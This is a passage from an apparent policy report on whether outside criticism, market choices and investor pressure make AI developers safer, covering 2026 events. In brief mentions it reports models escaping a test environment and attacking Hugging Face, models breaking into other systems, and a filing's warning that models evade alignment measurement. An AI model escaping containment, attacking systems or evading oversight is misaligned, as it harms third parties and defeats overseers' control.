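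Companies may instead have made these changes because they expected new laws, since a company that will be legally required to follow its framework has a reason to promise less in it. This explanation fits OpenAI's later conduct better than its earlier conduct. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that this document leaves out the commitment to stop development at critical capability levels, though the older framework remains in effect. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added their clauses about competitors before California passed its law. Anthropic also wrote a separate, thinner document for legal compliance, so the state was not enforcing the policy that contained its pledge. Competition is therefore the more convincing explanation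 for most of the retreat.

The companies still discuss pauses. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause within days of each other in 2026, and that the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. All of them set the condition that developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and on terms that others can verify, and none agreed to stop first.

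### A slowdown after an accident

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, probably because of a security incident rather than a campaign. On 21 July it disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that around 700 AI agents took part and that OpenAI needed a week to realise its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had made the attack public and reported it to the police.

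On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would add safeguards, update its safety framework and slow its training in the meantime. It cited the attack and a preliminary finding that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It paused some training and testing. On 28 August it restarted its largest training run, although, according to the coalition, it had still not updated the framework to specify safeguards for a model at that level.

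This is one of the few known cases in which a leading developer slowed its work for safety reasons, rather than only revising a document. Judging by the order of events, the accident and the test result are more likely causes than public criticism, though publicity about the attack may have made it harder to carry on as normal. The slowdown lasted only ten days, from the announcement to the restart of the largest run.

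### The resignations of autumn 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Within five days the post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar warning, his post reached 6 million views.

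Resignations can put pressure on a company in ways that outside criticism cannot, because employees know things outsiders don't and give something up by leaving. Coxon told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. That makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it doesn't show that he was right. He had been at Anthropic for a few months at most and had worked on training models, not on safety.

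Support from people who stayed probably mattered more. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". paddo thinks these replies explain why the post spread so far. It probably also spread because both companies had admitted that summer that their models had broken into other people's systems. The *Wall Street Journal* also published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted.

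David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's complaint drew less attention but bears more directly on disclosure, because outsiders rely on the documents he helped write. When someone like Robinson resigns in protest, however, the company loses an employee who might have argued for a franker report.

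### What the companies did next

Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities, but no company adopted one. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing AI development, which opened with the dangers of self-improving AI and the attack on Hugging Face. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But paddo points out that pacing in Amodei's essay "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". OpenAI went ahead with Astra. The 15 September issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported both the model's release and Coxon's resignation.

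The companies conceded more on disclosure and outside scrutiny. OpenAI reported further safety incidents on 16 September and set up a process for disclosing them. By the end of the month, companies were discussing whether to audit each other. The White House accord and Anthropic's decision to give METR wider access came next, by mid-October.

Coxon's post came before all of these steps, but so did the summer's accidents. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some tests after their models escaped, while they added monitoring. Coxon cannot have caused those pauses. California's attorney general was also investigating the attack on Hugging Face before Coxon resigned, and the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both companies on 14 October, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of OpenAI's first year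 under its new structure.

METR's new access is the change that the outcry is most likely to have helped bring about, because Amodei's essay inviting in outside evaluators came four days after Coxon's post. But given the break-ins and Anthropic's earlier work with METR, the outcry may only have hastened a decision the company was already close to making.

A comparison with 2024 suggests that what critics demanded mattered more than how many people heard them. Leike's post reached a small fraction of Coxon's audience, but within days OpenAI met a specific demand about its exit agreements. In 2026 a far larger audience heard a demand that would have required the companies to give up their position in the race, and they offered smaller concessions instead. Two episodes cannot establish a rule, but the late system card and the withdrawn pledges fit the same pattern.

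### Why Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board

The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the board of its nonprofit foundation, which controls the company. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported the appointment alongside warnings that AI was advancing faster than the means of keeping it safe. The appointment looks like a response to the outcry.

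But OpenAI had to make an appointment of some kind by late October. When it restructured its business a year earlier, state attorneys general had set conditions for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) required that, within a year, at least one director besides the chair of the safety committee sit only on the nonprofit's board. Every director except the chair also sat on the for-profit company's board. In its September update, Not For Private Gain complained that ten months had passed without such an appointment.

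OpenAI chose Christiano with about seven weeks left to make the appointment. As in the earlier example, an appointment due in that period had roughly a 1 in 7 chance of falling in the week of Coxon's post, so the timing is only modest evidence that the two were connected. The gap between them was also only one day. In that time, OpenAI could hardly have recruited Christiano and arranged for him to withdraw from OpenAI matters and model evaluations in his government job. At most, Coxon's post affected the date of the announcement.

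The company's explanation supports this reading. The OpenAI Foundation wrote that the appointment built on the structure set up in 2025, including its commitments to the attorneys general. It did not mention the resignation.

The agreement does not explain why OpenAI chose a safety researcher, since it required neither safety expertise nor a new director. OpenAI could have moved an existing director off the company's board instead. In July, it had appointed two finance executives to both boards. By September, it had chosen Paul Christiano, who had warned that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face is a plausible reason. *OpenAI Report Card* describes the choice as a public relations move,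 while Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies hire former officials to influence regulation. All three explanations could be partly right.

OpenAI needed a director by October because of its agreement with the attorneys general, and the events of the summer may explain why it picked this one. The agreement was also a concession. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business, and changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to Delaware News (2025). The attorneys general had legal authority over the nonprofit, so their intervention was more than criticism.

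Christiano's appointment changes who oversees OpenAI, not just what it publishes, but it is unknown whether it changes how OpenAI develops models. Only two of the foundation's 11 directors are now not also on the company's board, and Christiano has no vote on that board. The safety committee does sometimes use its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Longer or more frequent delays would be evidence that the appointment mattered.

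### The episodes side by side

The table covers the same questions for each episode. The last column is a judgement of how well the record supports the claim that outside criticism caused the change.

| Episode | Time lag | Company's explanation | Main rival explanation | What changed | Support for criticism as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases former staff from exit terms, 2024 | 6 days after the exposé | The terms were a mistake | Legal risk | Contracts | Strong |
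| Google publishes Gemini 2.5 Pro card, 2025 | 13 days after press criticism | The model was experimental, so no card was due yet | Google's own release schedule | Disclosure | Moderate |
| xAI publishes its full framework, 2025 | Six months after the deadline | None known | EU code of practice | Disclosure; a release past the limit followed | Weak |
| Anthropic revises its new policy, 2026 | 37 days after dropping its pledge | Clarification | Routine revision | Wording; pledge not restored | Weak |
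| OpenAI slows training, 2026 | 4 weeks after disclosing the attack | The attack and Astra's abilities | The same two events | Practice, briefly | Weak |
| OpenAI appoints Christiano, 2026 | 1 day after Coxon's post | Builds on its 2025 commitments | Deadline set by attorneys general | Oversight | Very weak for Coxon's post; possible for the summer's criticism |
| Anthropic gives METR more access, 2026 | 5 weeks after Coxon's post | Part of pacing AI development | Its own break-ins and earlier work with METR | Outside scrutiny | Moderate, as one cause of several |

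Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also loosened their pledges to pause, and later criticism did not lead any of them to reverse the change.

### The cases that nobody writes up

Even a careful study of these episodes would overstate how often criticism works, because a company's reversal is news, while an ignored complaint often gives journalists nothing to report. Suppose critics make 100 demands and companies meet ten. If journalists cover nine of the ten successes but only nine of the 90 failures, half of the published cases will be successes, although the true rate is one in ten.

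A lesser-known failure involved GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, which should have triggered extra safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI admitted that its measures might not appear to meet its framework's standard, but called the wording ambiguous and argued that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher reports that OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability, and that two outside critics considered the wording clear. OpenAI had already released the model, and no independent body could settle the dispute.

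Some successes also go unrecorded. A company may drop a plan because it expects an outcry, without outsiders ever knowing the plan existed. Kolter's two delays became public only because he had to testify in a lawsuit. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He may be right, but the discussions are private and his organisation has an interest in claiming credit.

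Researchers could avoid much of this bias by starting with a list of demands instead of a list of reversals, and recording what happened to each demand. The AI Safety Index's recommendations to each company are a small list of this kind. A longer list would have to include the demands that critics make in private, and companies would have to say which of those they had acted on.

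## Whether customers reward safer AI developers

The argument that market pressure makes AI developers safer depends on at least some customers taking their money elsewhere over safety concerns. Many people tell pollsters that they worry about AI companies, but what they buy is a better guide to whether a careless company loses business.

### What people tell pollsters

In a February 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI, although 63% had used it. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 US adults later that month, about half used chatbots and 59% did not trust companies to manage the technology responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). But this distrust gives customers no reason to prefer one AI company to another if they distrust them all equally.

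In a survey for Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, 52% of consumers said they would pay more for brands that were open about how they used AI with customers' data (Bernama's *Usercentrics* (2026)). Respondents did not have to spend any money, so the figure may overstate how many would actually pay more.

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) compared attitudes with behaviour among 1,999 Americans who used AI assistants. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained models on what they typed. Those who knew took more steps to protect themselves, even after Zou controlled for their level of concern. This is some evidence that disclosure helps, though people who look up a privacy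 policy may already have been planning to protect themselves.

Zou also asked people which companies they trusted most. Among people who had heard of an assistant but did not use it, 60% put Gemini in their top three, 54% ChatGPT and 41% Claude. The AI Safety Index ranked their developers in the reverse order a month later. Among Claude's own users, 76% put it in their top three, so people seem either to learn to trust an assistant by using it or to start using one they already trust. Either way, there is little sign that safety grades reach people who have not tried the product.

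Some people judge safety by popularity. Of the 21 people interviewed for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), 14 said that a tool's popularity had influenced their decision to adopt it, and 10 of those took popularity as a sign of stronger security and privacy. Customers who reason this way reward the market leader regardless of how careful it is.

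### Experiments with prices and labels

In a choice experiment, researchers show people imaginary products with randomly varied features and prices, and estimate from their choices how much each feature is worth to them. Zou's respondents each made six choices, each between two AI assistants. On average, they would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. Price was the most common main reason for a choice, at 38%.

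In a similar experiment with 833 Japanese adults, transparency had the largest effect on which assistant they chose, according to Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024). Transparency meant that the assistant explained how it reached its decisions, which helps the user. A company's publication of its tests for biological weapons doesn't help the user in this way. The lead researcher, Tomohiro Ioku, cautioned that cost remained a strong factor and that transparency was still a secondary concern for many consumers.

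Neither experiment included a safety grade. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2026) describes a published plan for a larger experiment, with about 5,000 Americans, that would vary the type of provider, performance, access and price, but it doesn't include a safety grade either. Experiments in which people choose between assistants that differ in price, ability and safety seem to be rare. Adding each developer's AI Safety Index grade to a design like Zou's would be an easy way to start.

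Researchers have done more work on labels, with mixed results. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports three studies in which a simple "trustworthy AI" certificate increased people's trust in a system and their intention to use it. Seeing certified systems also made people trust uncertified ones less. Unravelling requires this reaction, because it works only if customers treat a missing label as bad news. But in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), Dorsch and Deroy found that calling car AI "trustworthy" did not significantly change how 478 people judged particular situations, though it made the technology seem more benevolent. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier work, including a 2024 study in which certification labels had no effect.

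Warnings may change opinions more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people who used a chatbot that flattered them. The most explicit label slightly lowered their rating of its answers, by 0.14 standard deviations, and the labels had limited influence on whether people accepted its advice.

If a simple certificate makes people more willing to use an AI system, a certificate with lenient criteria might too, which would reward developers that adopt risk management in name only.

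### The boycott of ChatGPT

Consumers had a chance to act on their opinions in early 2026. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude models and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused (*Pathways to AGI*, 2026). Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and lost its contract on 27 February. Hours later, OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal with limits similar to Anthropic's (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). The deal was worth up to $200 million, and some users responded with a boycott (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, 2026).

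The most widely repeated figure, a 295% rise in US removals of the ChatGPT app, comes from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), by an analyst at the data company Sensor Tower. About four times as many people removed the app on Saturday as on Friday, but ChatGPT's US daily users fell by only 13% that Saturday and 5% on Sunday. They were just 2% below the previous week, so much of the fall may have been the usual weekend dip. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell more, by 17% over the week.

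Claude gained proportionally more than ChatGPT lost. Its US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, and passed ChatGPT's for the first time on 2 March. Claude started from a very low base, since ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

ChatGPT was back at the top of Apple's US app chart by mid-March, but Claude kept many of its gains. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal controversy* (2026) called the backlash short-lived. That is true of the chart, which reflects new downloads. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly data brief, put Claude's share of daily US chatbot app users at about 4% in February and 10% in March, and the next brief put it at 13.1% in April. The number of paying Claude customers also rose about 75% from January to mid-May, according to card payment data in The Next Web's *Claude is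 winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

The dispute does not explain all of this. *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (EMARKETER, 2026) reports that paid subscriptions to Claude rose fastest from late January through February, a period that began well before the contract collapsed. Anthropic had just launched new tools for programmers and office workers. It had also run a Super Bowl advertisement about OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. Claude had entered the app chart's top ten by 13 February.

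The decline in ChatGPT's share of daily US users is even harder to attribute to the boycott. The share fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, or about 2 percentage points a month, and then to 38.1% over the next three months, or about 2.4 points a month. The boycott therefore sped up the decline at most slightly. Removals of the app were still 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April, as Futurism reported from Sensor Tower's data, but ChatGPT also had more users to lose than in 2025. It was still gaining paid subscribers quickly (BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising*), and in May it passed a billion monthly users.

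Within days, OpenAI said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, and Sam Altman wrote that the company "shouldn’t have rushed to get this out on Friday", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The backlash is the most likely cause, as with OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, because the company responded quickly and admitted a mistake. The concession was again narrow. Altman did not offer to give up the contract, and OpenAI had already claimed that the contract contained the safeguards Anthropic wanted, so the amendment may mostly have made an existing limit more explicit.

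### A reaction to a political stance

The episode shows that consumers can switch quickly when a company's conduct offends them. It is much weaker evidence that they would reward a company for a good risk report. People were reacting to a fight with the government that anyone could follow from the headlines. President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", while a fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute praised it in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) for standing up to the government. Some of the new customers may have cared about surveillance, some about weapons and some about Trump.

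Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause dangerous development three days before it lost the contract. If customers had been following its safety commitments closely, this should have put some of them off, but there is no sign of that in the download figures. Most of the new users had probably never heard of the pledge.

*Pathways to AGI* takes the more hopeful view that the surge suggests Anthropic's mission and commercial interests may be aligned. The company's reputation for caution, built partly on years of published safety work, could have made its refusal more convincing. If so, disclosure indirectly helped it attract customers. But a rival with no such record might have attracted the same customers by refusing the same contract. Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also gained downloads that weekend.

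A safety failure would better test whether customers reward safer developers. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models over a disputed jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The Next Web suggested that this clash, too, had helped Claude with consumers, but the card data it cited ended in mid-May, before the shutdown.

### How businesses choose suppliers

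Business buyers have more reason to read safety documents than consumers do, and more staff to do it. Large companies often send suppliers a questionnaire about security and data handling before signing a contract. The supplier can answer with a system card, the results of outside tests or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate covers how the supplier manages AI and does not show that a particular model is safe.

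eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises purchasing teams to ask for current test results, plans for handling incidents, and an explanation of any major change to a developer's safety commitments. That last request would be awkward for the four developers that have loosened their pledges to pause. It is still only advice. To find out whether such documents decide who wins, a researcher would need to compare winning bids with losing ones, and companies seldom publish the losing ones. A buyer may also require a certificate from every bidder, in which case the certificate gets a supplier onto the shortlist but gives it no advantage over the others there.

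AI providers can also reassure customers without making their products safer. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that some providers have kept up sales by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. An indemnity gives the provider a reason to prevent those losses, but it also removes much of the customer's reason to check that the product is safe.

Purchasing power can push developers towards caution only if the buyer wants caution. Anthropic lost the Pentagon, a very large customer, because it would not remove its restrictions. The replacement contract was worth up to $200 million, about what 830,000 people would pay for a year of Claude at $20 a month.

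### Why American companies use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle roughly 80,000 customer conversations a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

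Chinese models are spreading among American businesses even though Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and DeepSeek all got a D- or worse in the July AI Safety Index. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said that companies driven by costs "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

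Montgomery's explanation may be too harsh. The chairmen, who want to restrict these models, found no American open-weight alternative that was competitive at the same price, so buyers' options differed in price or performance as well as safety. Airbnb also runs Qwen on infrastructure in the United States, which removes one worry about sending customers' data to China. A poor grade for planning to control superhuman AI has little bearing on whether a model can summarise a customer complaint. Airbnb could have checked carefully for the risks that would affect it and still chosen Qwen.

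Companies can use these models without paying the developer, which further weakens market pressure. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer, because anyone can download the weights. If either company stopped using a model on safety grounds, the developer would lose a user but no revenue. This could change, since the committees found that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Those users could ask for something in return during the negotiations.

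### Harm to people who are not customers

The harms that most worry AI safety researchers would fall largely on people who did not buy the product. Suppose that a safeguard costs a developer $2 per customer each month and prevents an average of $1 of harm to the customer and $9 of harm to other people. The safeguard is well worth having, because it prevents $10 of harm for $2. But a customer who considers only their own $1 benefit will pay only $1 more for it, so the developer loses $1 per customer each month. Better disclosure does not fix this, because a customer who knows all these figures may still choose the cheaper product.

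Cyberattacks that use AI can harm people who are not the AI developer's customers. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker, who chose the model, had no reason to be dissatisfied with it. The committees also report that someone with a few thousand dollars of computing power could strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model, which is good at writing complete cyberattacks. A delivery company that uses the same model to take inventory gains almost nothing if Z.ai makes those safeguards harder to remove.

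Customers do sometimes care about strangers. Many of those who deleted ChatGPT presumably objected to weapons that would never be aimed at them. In the example above, the safeguard pays for itself if customers give other people's losses, on average, at least a ninth of the weight they give their own. That seems a modest requirement, but customers would also have to know which developer had the safeguard and believe that it worked. They may not be willing to pay much for it either, since Zou's respondents would pay only about $3 a month to keep their own conversations out of training.

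Concern for strangers also depends on which harms get attention. In March, the *Washington Post* reported a possible link between Claude and a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use would not have broken Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision (Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). Those red lines had brought the company many new customers a few days earlier, and its number of paying customers was still rising in mid-May.

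## Whether investors and insurers press for safer practice

Investors can influence a developer by voting at its annual meeting, paying less for its shares or talking to its managers in private. Insurers can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. Any of these could make a company more careful, but investors can also use their influence to push for faster releases.

### What shareholders asked for

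In the United States, shareholders can put proposals on the ballot at a company's annual meeting. Most AI proposals ask for a report or a change in how the board works. They are usually advisory, so a board can ignore them even if they pass. Zepralka, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Proxy Season*, counted 20 AI proposals that season, up from 18 in 2025 and 12 in 2024. None had won a majority. Support ranged from 0% to 26%, with a median of about 10%.

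Most shareholder votes on AI took place at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta, though IBM, Apple and a few others also received proposals. The table draws on *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote, and on *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings.

| Company | What the proposal asked for | Support in 2025, where comparable | Support in 2026 |
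|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Amazon | A council of workers to advise on AI | – | 0.001% |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Alphabet | Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | – | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | More disclosure on climate goals, given data centres' power use | 8.2% | 7.3% |
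| Alphabet | AI oversight as a formal duty of the audit committee | – | 3.7% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use and AI development | – | 1.5% |
| Meta | Report on the risks of using data improperly to train AI | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Meta | Report on climate targets, similar to Amazon's | – | 6.9% |

None of these proposals was about testing a company's models for dangerous abilities or publishing better safety reports. The most popular was about greenhouse gases. A board would have learned little about whether its shareholders wanted safer models, even if many of them had voted for one of these proposals.

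Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The proposals that came back in 2026 got nearly the same support as before, so most of that year's fall probably came from new proposals that shareholders liked less, such as the workers' council.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal about the audit committee with some influence. Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, eight months before the vote, and then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal. But the committee met only once that year, and its creation would be evidence of shareholder influence only if shareholders had raised the subject with Alphabet before October.

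### How founders' votes change the result

Alphabet's founders and other insiders own Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. These are 6.9% of the company's shares but have 58.9% of the votes, so their owners can together defeat any proposal.

They also make support among other shareholders look smaller than it is. The proposal on training data got 1,511 million votes out of 12,370 million, or 12.2%. Class B shares had 8,358 million votes. If all of them went against the proposal, support among the remaining shareholders was

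$$\frac{1{,}511}{12{,}370 - 8{,}358} = \frac{1{,}511}{4{,}012} \approx 38\%.$$

Alphabet does not publish results by class, so this figure is an estimate. It is also an upper bound, because support among the other shares would be lower if some Class B shares had backed the proposal or had not voted. If each Class B share had carried one vote, support would have been about 31%. The proposal would still have failed, but a board would find it harder to dismiss nearly a third of the vote than an eighth.

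The same correction raises support for the misinformation proposal from 9% to 29%, and for the audit committee proposal from 4% to about 12%. It also explains why climate proposals seemed much more popular at Amazon, which has no shares with extra votes. Without Class B shares, Alphabet's climate proposal would have received about 23%, slightly more than Amazon's.

### Which proposals reach the ballot

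A company can leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot if the proposal breaks the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff whether the staff agreed with an exclusion. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop giving their views on nearly all such requests for the 2026 season, citing a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown.

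In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals from its ballot. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none of them went to a vote.

Other companies did not follow Amazon's example. Alphabet tried to exclude one proposal each year, and Meta tried to exclude two in 2025 and none in 2026. Zepralka and colleagues found no material rise in exclusions across the market, partly because companies feared that shareholders would sue. Since about 90% of AI proposals have reached a vote since 2024, the staff's withdrawal probably kept few of them off the ballot. It may matter more in later years if companies learn they can exclude a proposal without much risk.

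### Pressure in private

Large investors often prefer to raise concerns with managers directly. If a fund persuades a company to delay a model, neither has to disclose it, so private pressure could be more effective than the votes suggest and leave no public evidence.

US regulators have made it riskier for large investors to press companies for changes. An investor with more than 5% of a company can file a short disclosure form as long as it is not trying to influence who controls the company. In February 2025 the SEC's staff revised their guidance, casting doubt on whether investors who press managers for changes can still use the short form. Zepralka and colleagues report that many passive investors, such as index funds, changed how they deal with companies as a result. These funds are among the largest shareholders in the big technology companies.

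Venture capital firms have more power over young developers, which need their money to survive. In November 2023, about 35 of these firms signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI drawn up by the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs. They agreed to encourage the start-ups they fund to forecast risks, test their products and be open about them. A firm could keep that promise just by recommending a few documents. Since venture firms fund hundreds of AI start-ups, researchers could compare those backed by signatories with similar ones backed by other firms to see whether the commitments made a difference. The comparison group would be much larger than the one available for the leading developers.

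Some published research for investors includes little on safety as a separate topic. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, scored Anthropic on five dimensions before the AI company's share sale. Governance made up a fifth of the score, and no dimension was called safety. The governance score covered questions such as whether the founders would control Anthropic and whether its Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. These questions affect who could stop a dangerous release, but they also matter to investors who only care about who controls the company's spending.

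### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. US law required it to list the risks to investors, so this disclosure was not voluntary. Companies also have a selfish reason to be thorough, because shareholders who lose money may sue over an omitted risk.

The law does not set a length, however, and Anthropic's list of risks was unusually long. It ran to 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the risks filled 93 of 335 pages. In the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI, they filled 38 of more than 250.

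Anthropic warned in the filing that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and said that people inside the company had raised this concern. It said that its own safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had got around them before (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", because the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). METR had raised a similar doubt the week before.

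The filing describes these harms as possible costs to Anthropic, as securities law requires. Chakravorti objects that it leaves out much of the harm AI could do to everyone else. For example, it mentions overreliance on AI once and does not mention workers losing their skills. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to outsiders. Investors might also want to read it, since a court or a new law could later make the company pay for that harm.

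The filing also suggests why investors who care only about profit might prefer a company to say less about risk. Anthropic warned that its statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". Its public position on safety could also bring investigations, selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. These risks of disclosure have nothing to do with rivals.

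### Whether safety commitments could cost money

Anthropic says in its IPO filing that it may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use after assessing its risks (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). Any of these steps could reduce revenue. The company also tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

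Neither statement commits Anthropic to give up a particular amount of money or to stop at a particular level of danger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a close reading that the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would not slow frontier model development unless the rest of the industry did too. That fits the policy Anthropic adopted in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

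According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), Amodei promised on the day trading began to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. The filing had given investors a much more conditional statement.

Sharma suggests asking the finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost before the board approves a launch. Mowshowitz's figures allow a rough estimate for Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had about $131 billion on hand before the share sale. A whole quarter without revenue would cost it about an eighth of that money. Delaying one new model would cost less, because customers could keep using the old ones. Anthropic could therefore afford a short delay, but its commitment to spend roughly $800 billion on computing would make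 a long one much harder to sustain.

The new shareholders would have little say over such a delay. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect a majority of the board, and a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the case. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* puts Anthropic's last private valuation at $965 billion, and at that valuation a stake that large would cost tens of billions of dollars.

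This structure protects Anthropic's managers from shareholders who want faster releases and from any who want slower ones. Investors generally dislike public benefit corporations because they give boards more power, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

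### What the share price shows

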